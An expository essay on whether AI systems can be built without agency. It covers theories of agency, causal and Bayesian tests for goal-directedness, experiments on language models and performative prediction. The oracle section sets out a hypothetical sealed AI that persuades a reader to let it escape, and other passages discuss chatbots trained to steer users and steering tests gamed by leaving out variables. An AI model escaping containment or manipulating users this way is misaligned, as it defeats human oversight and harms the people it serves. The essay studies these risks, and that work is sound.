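# Can AI systems be designed without agency?

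## What agency means and why interaction might make it unavoidable

Agency is the capacity to act, but philosophers, sociologists and computer scientists disagree about what it requires. On some accounts an agent needs conscious intentions, while on others it only needs to have an effect. The disagreement matters for AI safety because a system that pursues goals may pursue the wrong ones. Some researchers therefore propose building useful AI that isn't an agent, such as a system that only makes predictions or answers questions. One objection is that no such system can exist, because anything people interact with affects them, and affecting people is already a way of acting. On this view, designers can shape an AI system's agency but cannot remove it.

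*Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026) describes a companion chatbot, Day, that 22 adults talked with for a month. At one point Day suggested a visit to a bookstore, and the participant and his girlfriend went. One could say that Day sent them there, since they might not otherwise have gone, or that it acted no more than a poster in the shop window would have, since it only produced a line of text and they decided to go. More detail about the trip would not settle whether Day acted, but it would help to know whether the suggestion came up because of what it was likely to lead to.

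Day runs on a language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. Software picks one of the likely pieces, adds it to the text and runs the computation again, building the reply piece by piece. Developers train the model by running it over enormous amounts of text and adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes most current AI systems as still essentially prediction machines of this kind, though increasingly able to generalise to new uses. To turn a model into a chatbot, developers usually train it further on examples and ratings of good replies and put written instructions before the conversation.

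In the AI industry, an agent now commonly means a language model with tools. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) uses this as its working definition and counts other programs, online services and extra computing power as tools. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool, the surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there, often for many rounds. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) compares producing a literature review with a search engine, where the user types the queries, follows the links, reads the papers and writes the document, to using a more agentic system, where the user only names the topic. Chan and colleagues think a system has more agency the less its users need to specify how it should reach a goal, the more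 directly it affects the world, the more it behaves as if it had an objective, and the further ahead it plans. A chatbot without tools scores lower on most of these, but the objection to non-agentic AI is meant to apply to it too.

### The argument from interaction

Reconstructed step by step, the objection is this:

1. An AI system in use interacts with people.
2. In an interaction, each party affects the other.
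3. To affect another is to exercise agency.
4. So an AI system in use has agency.

The first two steps are easy to accept. Even systems that seem to interact very little can affect people. Chai and Railton mention programs that recognise handwritten digits or predict protein structures, which people do not usually count as agents because they only predict and categorise. But a biologist may change her next experiment after reading a predicted structure. In a conversation, the effects clearly run both ways, since the model computes its reply from text that includes what the user types. Anyone who doubts the second step can take it as a definition of "interaction".

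Step 3 is a claim about what agency is, and the whole argument depends on it. As Chan and colleagues note, agency in everyday use means the ability to take actions or affect outcomes. These are two different abilities, because on most theories of action a thing can affect an outcome without taking an action. So the argument has to be made separately for each meaning, with that meaning held fixed from step 3 to the conclusion.

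### Influence

The weakest meaning of agency is influence, which is making a difference to another entity, with or without a goal. Its best-known defender is the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who worked in actor-network theory, the study of society through the links among people and things. For Latour, as Timaite and Castelle (2025) explain in *Agents without Agency*, an actor is whatever makes a difference. He objected that if only humans with intentions can act, it is hard to see how a hammer, a basket or a door closer could act. On this view, a door closer is an actor if what happens in the building is different with it than without it. *Extended Creativity* (2025), a framework for creative work by people and AI together, similarly defines agency in general as the capacity to produce effects or bring about change within a system.

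With this meaning, step 3 is true by definition and the argument succeeds. Day is an actor, and so is the poster in the shop window. But the conclusion then means only that an AI system in use makes a difference to people. Advocates of non-agentic AI don't need to deny this, since a system that made no difference to anybody would be useless. They were worried about systems pursuing the wrong goals, and a door closer doesn't pursue any. The argument is a problem for their plan only if a reader accepts step 3 in Latour's sense and then reads the conclusion in a stronger sense, which is a fallacy of equivocation.

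Latour's definition raises a problem, because things without goals can do harm (a door closer can crush a finger). Showing that a system has no goals therefore doesn't show that it is safe.

### Steering and intention

In a stronger sense, agency means steering, or selecting outputs because of the effects they will have, so that the outputs would change if the effects changed. This is close to what computer scientists mean by an agent, though the standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, has used both looser and tighter definitions. The 1995 edition, which Miehling and colleagues quote, defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, which includes a thermostat. The 2021 edition, in the passage that Chan and colleagues cite, defines a *rational* agent as one that selects the action with the highest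 expected score on its performance measure, given what it has perceived and the knowledge its designers built in. Such an agent chooses actions for their expected effects, so it may choose differently if it learns that those effects have changed.

Two chatbots might both recommend the bookstore for different reasons. The first does so because similar suggestions tend to follow similar conversations in its training text, and it would produce the same sentence even if the user never left the house. The second has been trained to get lonely people out of the house, and it recommends the bookstore because this user likes books and will probably go. If he had preferred football, it would have suggested a match. Both recommendations have the same wording and lead to the same outing, but only the second chatbot steers the user. Since a system can affect someone without steering them, step 3 is false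 on this meaning and the argument fails. The comparison with what a system would do if its actions had different effects is the core of a causal criterion for agents developed by Kenton and colleagues. Real chatbots may still steer people, but the fact that they affect people is not enough to show it.

Philosophers have often required more for agency than steering. *Social Agency for Artifacts* (Symons and Abumusab, 2024) describes a standard view, which it traces to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, that the concept of agency depends on a prior notion of intention. Davidson held that actions differ from mere movements in being caused by the agent's reasons. On this view, Step 3 fails even in very ordinary cases. A man who sneezes and wakes the baby has affected the baby, but not for a reason.

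*AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) uses an even stricter definition of agency, which requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, an alternative one could have taken, a moment of conscious decision, and responsibility. It argues that AI systems don't meet this definition because people set their purposes from outside, and developers deliberately add even the randomness in a chatbot's replies. That may be a good reason to hold developers responsible, but steering is still a concern because a system can select its outputs for their effects no matter who chose the goal. Philosophers also disagree about whether agency requires this much. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, point to a rival tradition in which genuine agency needs no prior intention, and their own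 account of AI agency does not require human-like mental states. This seems the sensible choice for the safety question, because a system that reliably picks whatever sentence will get the user to do something is a concern whether or not it has an inner life.

### Attribution and autonomy

Some sociologists study attributed agency, that is, whether people treat a system as an agent, whatever goes on inside it. Fabian Anicker and colleagues, whom Timaite and Castelle follow, want to drop the question of what agency really is and ask how people tell agents from non-agents, and under what conditions they begin to treat AI systems as agents. Timaite and Castelle also cite an experiment by Anicker and Flaßhoff in which some participants described a chatbot as agent-like in a questionnaire afterwards and others did not.

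The explanation lies partly with the observer and partly with the design. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites perception studies in which simple patterns of motion gave viewers an impression of life and purpose. *Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?* (2024) describes a spectrum from artefacts people interpret in social ways to artefacts they treat as social actors, and cues such as first-person speech and expressions of emotion push a chatbot towards the social-actor end.

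With this meaning, the argument's result depends on the observer. Day affected its users, and at least some of them spoke of it as having a mind of its own. A spam filter affects everyone with an email account, but hardly anyone regards it as an agent. So step 3 is sometimes true and sometimes false, and no general conclusion about AI follows. A system can also steer without being regarded as an agent, or be regarded as one without steering. If a developer removed the chatbot's first-person pronouns and show of feeling, users might stop thinking of it as an agent even though it still selected advice in the same way.

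Autonomy is different again, although people often use the word interchangeably with "agency". It is how much a system does without a person deciding or approving the step. Chan and colleagues use the roboticist George Bekey's definition, the ability to run without a human operator for a long period. They observe that many factory robots have plenty of autonomy but, in their view, no agency, because the robots affect only the product in front of them. *Extended Creativity* likewise allows for a system that works independently but lacks agency because its actions have no meaningful impact. Someone who holds Latour's view would answer that the robots' product is an effect too. Step 3 fails here as well, since an adviser that may do nothing without approval can still change a person's mind, as Day did with no power to take anyone anywhere. Designers can also turn autonomy up or down, and some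 researchers grade systems by levels of it, so autonomy looks like the easiest kind of agency to avoid.

### Whether there is anything further to find

A defender of the argument can reply that this sorting begs the question, because it assumes that behind the effects and the attributions there is a further fact, inside the machine, about whether it is really an agent. On the relational view there is no such fact. Agency arises between parties, or one party ascribes it to another, and it is not a property of an individual. Timaite and Castelle defend a version of this view and quote the linguistic anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote in 2001 that agency is not a quantity one can measure and that talk of having more or less of it is not useful.

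Timaite and Castelle take some of their evidence from grammar. In some languages, including Samoan, speakers can mark "the boy" in "the boy threw the rock" differently from "the boy" in "the boy fell", so anthropologists can see whom they regard as an agent and when. Timaite and Castelle also compared six definitions of an AI agent from the mid-1990s. Five placed agency entirely in the individual system and left out accountability, which means being open to praise, blame and demands for reasons. The sixth, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, treated autonomy as a social notion.

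If they are right, engineers cannot build a non-agentic system by changing what is inside it. But the argument from interaction would also need to change, because it concludes that an AI system *has* agency, and the relational view rules that out. Timaite and Castelle are suspicious of companies that advertise the growing agency of their products, because people who believe this may blame the product instead of the company.

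In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) reach a related position from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. They define agency as the capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and split it into four conditions: the system has a boundary with its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice the observer has to make first.

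A boundary drawn around a man with a stick may include the stick or leave it out. Whether a system is the source of its action depends on which variables the causal model includes. A rule that maps each input to an output can be described as adaptive, because different inputs give different outputs, or as fixed, because the same input always gives the same output.

The hardest part of defining agency is saying when a system has a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the description "has the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees", and a rock rolling downhill fits "has the goal of rolling downhill". Similarly, a reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, because every action earns the same reward and is therefore optimal. We need an extra principle to say that a system *meaningfully* has a goal, such as asking whether the description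 helps to predict what the system does. Abel and colleagues call a set of choices like this a reference frame and conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to one. They offer a philosophical argument for this and leave a formal proof to later work.

This is a good argument against anyone who expects a single answer independent of any frame, but it is weaker support for the claim that there is nothing to find. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, yet two observers who agree on the frame can measure a car's speed, and one of them can get it wrong. Once we fix the boundary of a chatbot and say which effects matter, whether its advice would change if those effects did is an ordinary question. The point about goals is also limited, as Abel and colleagues mention themselves, because behaviour leaves the reward undetermined only "without intervention". A person who only watches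 the broken thermostat in a mild week may think it is regulating the temperature, but she will learn that it isn't if she opens a window in January. The choice of frame need not be as arbitrary as they say, since somebody who wants to know whether a chatbot will manipulate its users already has a reason to draw the boundary around the deployed system and look at what the users do.

Some relational theories in sociology also keep a role for the agent's internal states. According to *Agency in the Age of AI* (2025), one leading version gives primacy to interactions, but its three-part definition of human agency is surprisingly similar to the Planning Theory, which describes agency in terms of beliefs, goals and partial plans.

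### Minimal social agency

Symons and Abumusab's account of artificial social agency is the closest thing to a published defence of step 3. They reject what they call threshold accounts, which treat a single feature, such as consciousness or intention, as necessary for any agency. They argue that agency comes in kinds and degrees, and that ethical judgments require these finer distinctions. An anti-lock braking system applies and releases the brakes faster than a driver can notice, so the driver cannot be held responsible for each adjustment. After a crash with the autopilot on, dividing the blame between the driver and the developers requires knowing which decisions the car made. This does not make the car itself blameworthy, because on their view something can be an agent without being a moral agent.

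A less demanding definition of agency comes from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), and it has three conditions. The system must be an individual distinct from its surroundings, it must be a source of activity in an asymmetrical relation with its environment, and it must regulate that activity by some norm. A cloud and a gliding bird illustrate the difference. Both drift through the air, but outside forces and the cloud's own physical make-up account for everything it does, while the bird makes small movements to change its path.

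Symons and Abumusab find the same features in chatbots, at the level of conversation. If a conversation is taking place, it has distinguishable parties, and the chatbot is one of them. The chatbot adjusts its replies according to its own internal constraints. It also follows rules, such as the 23 that DeepMind built into its chatbot Sparrow. They conclude that chatbots have at least minimal social agency, without consciousness or intentions of their own.

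Critics can challenge the third condition, normativity. Miehling and colleagues read it in Barandiaran's work as the capacity to generate one's own goals, which takes much more than obeying a developer's rules. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that current AI has even basic agency. They say a bacterium constantly adjusts itself to stay alive, whereas AI systems optimise objectives that somebody else specified and do not adapt to new contexts while running. The claim about adaptation no longer fits well, because an AI agent that tries a tool, reads the error message and tries something else is adapting within the task, even though its internal numbers stay the same. Most systems do optimise objectives set by others, but Chai and Railton do not think this disqualifies them as agents.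 They are willing to call a robot vacuum cleaner a very modest sort of agent if it learns a map of the room and switches itself on when the floor is dusty.

Timaite and Castelle make the opposite objection, that Symons and Abumusab still treat agency as something an individual entity has. Symons and Abumusab are more convincing here. They argue that a chatbot's status cannot depend on how people perceive it, because developers give chatbots first-person pronouns and invented life stories to exploit the human habit of seeing minds everywhere. If agency depended only on perception, a company could give its chatbot more agency by inventing a life story for it.

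Even so, Symons and Abumusab's account does not justify step 3. A cloud affects everyone it rains on, but they do not consider it an agent, so affecting others cannot be sufficient for agency. They argue for the conclusion separately, from asymmetry and rules, and by that argument a question-answering system with a few built-in rules of conversation would probably qualify as an agent too. Someone who wants to build non-agentic AI can accept this, because a system can follow such rules without choosing any reply for its effects. For example, a rule against pretending to have a body only restricts what a chatbot may say about itself.

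## How to test whether a system steers or only has effects

One can test whether a system steers by changing what its actions lead to and seeing whether it acts differently. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a formal procedure. It defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. But a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Someone who only watched the rock and the firm would see that both are well suited to an outcome, and would have to change the pipe and the customers to see that only the firm adapts.

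### Causal graphs and mechanisms

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly influences another. Kenton and colleagues use the example of a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right (D). The floor is icy, so its final position (X) has a 0.75 probability of being the side it chose and a 0.25 probability of being the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The graph is D → X → U.

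This graph shows only that D influences U, and it would look the same if D were the movement of a clockwork toy that always goes right. Kenton and colleagues therefore add a second node for each variable, called a mechanism variable, which represents how the original variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of X is the chance of slipping, the mechanism of U is where the cheese tends to be, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's decision rule. An experimenter can then change one mechanism and see whether another changes in response.

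Suppose the mouse lands on the side it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, where the second term is the chance that it slips to the left and the cheese is there. If it goes left, the probability is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30, so a mouse that wants cheese goes right. The experimenter then changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1. Going right now succeeds with probability 0.30 and going left with probability 0.70, so a mouse that has learned of the change goes left. Because changing the cheese's mechanism changes the mouse's decision rule, there is an arrow from the mechanism to the rule.

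Changing the ice has a similar result. If the cheese is back on the right but the mouse lands where it chose only a quarter of the time, going left is again the better choice, with a 0.70 chance of getting the cheese instead of 0.30. So there is also an arrow from the ice to the decision rule. Both arrows run backwards, from what happens after the choice to the rule for making it. The clockwork toy has neither arrow, although it gets the cheese as often as the mouse in the original set-up, 70% of the time.

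Two more interventions test what the mouse is trying to get. First, the experimenter makes the mouse's final position irrelevant to whether it gets cheese. The mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means. Next, the experimenter disconnects the mouse's choice from its position, so the choice has no effect. If the mouse still changed its rule whenever the cheese moved, it could not be doing so to get the cheese, though the smell might simply pull it that way. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow *terminal* if it survives when the first variable loses its further effects and disappears when the second variable loses its effects. The arrow from cheese to decision rule is terminal, which identifies D as a decision and U as the goal it serves.

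Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the right graph, but under strong assumptions. For instance, agents must choose optimally, and the experimenter must be able to set every mechanism at will. The system must also be able to find out about each change, perhaps over many repeated trials. A real system that fails to adapt may therefore have no goal, or it may have missed the change or been unable to work out what to do about it.

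### Adaptation by the system and by its makers

Suppose somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still turn it on whenever the room gets cold, making the room colder. The thermostat doesn't adapt to the change, so it is not an agent by the causal criterion. But its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat and its design process together do adapt. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way. They count the training process as an agent because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. The trained policy generally isn't an agent once its internal numbers are fixed.

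This matters for safety because a fixed policy can keep doing what training selected it to do. A company might reward a chatbot during training whenever a lonely user leaves the house, and then freeze its weights. The chatbot may keep recommending a bookstore after the store has closed, and so fail the test. But it recommends bookstores because such advice got users to leave the house during training, and the company would have to change the training to remove that tendency.

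If we include the makers, though, almost anything made for a purpose will pass the test. A mason who cuts a rock to fit a pipe would cut a bigger one for a wider pipe, so the rock and the mason together pass, and so does a door closer together with its manufacturer. It is then more useful to ask which effects the making process responds to. The thermostat's designers cared about room temperature, whereas a training process that scores a chatbot by whether users come back the next day responds to the chatbot's effects on people, which is a much better reason to worry.

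Language models complicate the distinction between a system and its makers. Their internal numbers are also usually fixed after training, but their input can describe what their actions will do. If a user mentions that the bookstore has closed and the chatbot suggests the library, the system has adapted without retraining. Researchers can therefore run a version of the causal test on a language model by changing a sentence in its instructions.

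### Goals as a way of predicting behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett took a different approach, which requires no intervention. He distinguished two strategies for predicting what a thing will do. In the *physical stance*, we work from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. In the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and ask what such an agent would do. Dennett held that we are justified in saying something has goals when doing so helps us predict its behavior.

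*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) applies this to three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so it is easier to predict with Newtonian physics. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when the temperature falls below the setting" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, picks moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot.

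The two approaches lead to different conclusions about this network. If the rules changed so that the player with less territory won, the network would keep playing as before, so by the causal criterion it is not an agent when considered apart from its training process. By Dennett's standard, it is a good candidate for an agent, at least while people play ordinary Go.

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice of stance into a calculation. One hypothesis is that the system is a device, which maps inputs to outputs, and the other is that it is an agent, which pursues some goal with occasional mistakes. They give the two equal odds beforehand and apply Bayes' rule:

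$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}$$

Here $M_g$ is the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is an agent, averaged over possible goals, and $M_d$ is its probability if the system is a device, averaged over possible devices. The test case was an object moving around a grid that contained four coloured balloons. When the object ran in circles for 25 steps, the probability that it was an agent was a few in a billion. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the probability that it was a device was about one in a thousand. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because even an inefficient route was hard to explain without the goal.

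MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, developed a score for how far a system pursues a particular goal, called maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG. They first work out how something pursuing the goal would behave at each possible level of success. For each level, they take the most random behaviour that achieves it, to avoid assuming anything else about the system. Then they ask how much better the best of these models predicts the system than random guessing does:

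$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

In this formula, $U$ is the goal, $\pi$ is the system's actual behaviour, $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over that behaviour, and $\Pi_U$ is the set of models. Each $D$ is a decision, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information available when making it, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options.

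In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse can see which side the cheese is on and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best model gives this move a probability of 0.8, so its average log score is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing has a log score of ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since one can predict its behaviour perfectly by reversing the goal. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

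MEG has some advantages over the causal criterion. It comes in degrees, it doesn't assume that agents are optimal, and nobody has to label the mechanisms first. Like the causal criterion, it gives a score of zero for any goal the system cannot affect. But it can also give a high score to a fixed habit that happens to serve a goal. Suppose a chatbot can suggest either the bookstore or a football match, and suggests the bookstore to everyone. A researcher scores it against the goal of getting people out of the house. If every user in the sample loves books, the goal predicts every suggestion and the chatbot gets the maximum score of 0.69. If half of them would only go out for football, the best model does no better than a coin toss and the score drops to 0. The second sample gives the right answer because the same suggestion leads to different results for different users, and the causal test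 introduces this kind of variation by design. Kenton and colleagues make a similar complaint about the calculation by Orseau and colleagues, which uses only what a system actually does and so might classify the rock in the pipe as an agent.

### Whether the answer depends on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of this kind is objective. They say a score only measures how well a formal model fits the system. In one of their examples, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it moves, so random behaviour looks the same as optimal behaviour. This isn't a serious problem for MEG. If every move has the same value, the only model in the set is random guessing and the score is zero. That seems right, since we can't learn whether the mouse wants to reach the black hole by watching it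 move.

Rajcic and Søgaard are more convincing about how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. An experimenter can separate these by swapping the cheese or feeding the mouse beforehand, but some finer distinctions will always remain untested. They also say that the calculations become intractable when two mice each react to what the other might do. The procedure in *Discovering Agents* has a related problem, because it classifies a human and a robot with the same goal as one agent. Both problems limit tests of systems that work with other systems.

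Abel and colleagues base part of their case for frame dependence on an example from Kenton and colleagues, which shows how the verdict depends on the variables in the model. The variables are a blueprint, the thermometer made from it, and whether the thermometer reads correctly. With all three in the model, the blueprint counts as a decision and the correct reading as its goal, because the designer would draw a different blueprint if people measured temperature on another scale. The thermometer counts as the decision if the modeller leaves out the blueprint, and as the goal if she leaves out the correct reading instead.

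So the same object can be a decision in one model and a goal in another. This doesn't undermine the criterion, because both models predict the same outcomes. Changing the temperature scale before the design stage would produce a different thermometer, whichever variables the model includes. When a variable is missing, its label moves to a neighbouring variable. Likewise, "the thermostat adapts" can be false of the device on the wall and true of the device together with its designers, because these are two different systems. Whether to include the makers can depend on the facts. If a company retrains its chatbot every week on users' reactions, the training process is still running and belongs inside the system's boundary.

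Frame dependence weakens negative results more than positive ones. A tester who has no variable for the user's mood cannot discover that a chatbot steers it. A negative result shows only that the tester found no steering towards the effects she varied, using changes the system could notice. A company could get a negative result by leaving out variables that might reveal steering, so anyone relying on such a test needs to know which effects it covered.

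### Measurements on language models

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) measured how fully language models use their abilities to pursue a goal they have been given. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks with simulated blocks, such as building the tallest possible tower from two blocks after taking noisy measurements of their heights. Because a model may fail a task through lack of ability, they also tested each skill by itself and used the results to estimate how well the model would do if it used its skills fully. A model scores 1 if it matches this estimate, 0 if it does no better than random choices, and 0.5 if it is halfway between.

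Most of the models fell short of 1. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then continued without taking more. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the level its skills allowed. The researchers ran these tests in March and April 2025, so the scores are out of date. The bigger limitation for the question of steering is that Everitt and colleagues measured only effort towards the goal in the prompt. They say models may have other goals from training, such as finishing quickly.

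*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that matches the causal criterion more closely. GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, had to move through grids towards a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key in all 100 runs. When the door was removed and the key had no use, the model picked it up in only 17% of runs. These results suggest that one model can steer and follow a habit in the same task. Most of the behaviour depended on what the key would do, but some of it apparently didn't, since 75% of the model's wrong moves in the version without the door were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect an association from training, because keys in games usually mean progress.

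It is harder to show that a model cares about consequences beyond its task. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes a direct attempt with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model wrote two versions of a piece such as an essay or a grant abstract, from prompts that differed only in what success would bring about. For example, one prompt might promise to save the lives of people of one nationality, and the other the lives of people of another. Judges who could not see the promised outcomes then compared the two versions. If a model steered towards the outcomes it preferred, it should have done better work for them. The paper reports that the models' preferences did not have this effect. This is some evidence against steering towards such distant outcomes, but only for these tasks. A model's work may also have stayed the same because it didn't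 treat the promise as real or was already writing as well as it could.

Researchers can also look inside a model. Arghal and colleagues trained a second, small network to reconstruct the grid from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity, which produced a blurry map. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were right according to this map, as were 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid. The model may often have been heading for the goal's location on this map, so some of its failures may have come from errors about the grid rather than a lack of direction. But when the researchers altered the internal activity to move the goal on the map, the model's choices changed only if they altered every layer of the network at once, and they don't claim to have shown that the map causes the moves.

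Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) give stronger causal evidence in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, which studies a model writing computer code. Their prompts listed two to four operations to program in order, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. They found 122 attention heads (components that carry information from earlier text to the current position) whose combined output represented the next operation. They could get a correct description of the operation from this output more than 90% of the time, three tokens (words or word fragments) before the model began to write it. They then copied the output into a run where the model was writing in another programming language. From the same position, the model programmed the copied operation about 87% of the time, with different code suited to the new language.

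The model represents what it is about to do separately from how it will do it, which is a large part of what people mean by having a goal. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that it keeps rereading the task in the prompt and comparing it with the code so far to determine what remains, rather than carrying the goal forward from word to word. When they changed what the heads read from the prompt halfway through an operation, the model switched to a different one. However, every operation came from the user's list. A system that steers would be expected to look for another route around obstacles, but models of this size did not reliably hold to a goal when the researchers introduced them.

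## A question-answering system whose answers change events

An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined it as a way to limit the danger from a superintelligent system, which might use its great power over the future to pursue flawed goals. An oracle can't transfer money, operate machines or copy itself to another computer. A person reads each answer and decides what to do with it, and so may catch a mistake before it does harm. Many people also hope that a system built only to report what is true would have no reason to pursue anything else. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom still saw considerable difficulties with this design.

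One difficulty is that answers have effects. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) imagine a perfectly sealed oracle that can affect the world only through its answers. They make the worst-case assumptions that escaping would earn it the highest possible reward and that at least one answer would persuade somebody to let it out, so the oracle gives that answer. This oracle is already an agent, since it has the goal of escaping from the start. But an oracle rewarded only for accuracy can also gain by influencing its readers, because an answer may change the event it describes.

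Long before AI, social scientists debated whether a prediction could be correct if publishing it changed events. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, traces the debate to Oskar Morgenstern, who claimed in 1928 that correct public predictions of social events were impossible. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied with a proof that a correct prediction exists if people's reactions vary continuously with what they read. On a graph of an event's chance against the published forecast, both values lie between 0 and 1, so an unbroken curve from the left edge of the square to the right edge must meet the diagonal, where the two values are equal. A forecast at that point is still correct after everybody has read it. The curve may meet the diagonal several times, in which case several different forecasts would each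 be correct if published.

### Two ways to lower a predictor's loss

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the problem into machine learning. The paper calls a prediction performative if it changes the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge her a higher interest rate, which makes her more likely to default.

Let $\theta$ stand for a model's adjustable numbers and $\ell(Z;\theta)$ for its loss, or penalty for error, on a data point $Z$. Machine learning usually assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace this with a distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ that depends on which model people are using. The model's average loss on the data it brings about is its *performative risk*:

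$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

Because $\theta$ appears twice, there are two ways to make this number smaller. One is to predict the data better, and the other is to bring about data that are easier to predict. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk, by whichever route. A *performatively stable* model meets a different condition:

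$$\theta_{PS}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

No other model would better predict the data that result from a stable model's deployment, so retraining on those data gives the same model. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares a stable model to an echo chamber because the data never contradict the model, even though another model might have had a lower loss on the data its own deployment would have produced.

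A common loss for probability forecasts is the Brier loss, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the forecast is $f$ and the true probability is $p$, the expected Brier loss is

$$(p-f)^2+p(1-p)$$

as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, set out. The first term measures the forecaster's error. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and is largest at $p=0.5$.

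Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models with a biased coin. In a simplified version, the coin lands heads with probability 0.7 when the forecast is 0.5, and each further 0.1 on the forecast adds 0.02 to that probability. Repeated retraining moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.7, then 0.74, then 0.748, until it settles at 0.75. This forecast is stable and exactly right, with an expected loss of 0.1875. But a forecast of 0.833 has a lower expected loss of 0.1833. It raises the probability of heads to only 0.767, so it is wrong by 0.067, but the coin is now more predictable, which more than offsets the error. In general, if the coin's bias is $\mu$ and the strength of the forecast's influence is $\varepsilon$, the stable forecast is $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ above one half and the optimal forecast is $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$ above it.

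When predictions influence events only weakly, a stable model, meaning one that retraining leaves unchanged, is close to the model with the lowest loss on the events it influences. Perdomo and colleagues prove this for a class of well-behaved loss functions, and also prove that retraining then converges to a single stable model. If the influence is abrupt, there may be no stable model. For example, if an event happens only when the forecast is below one half, retraining switches the forecast between 0 and 1 forever.

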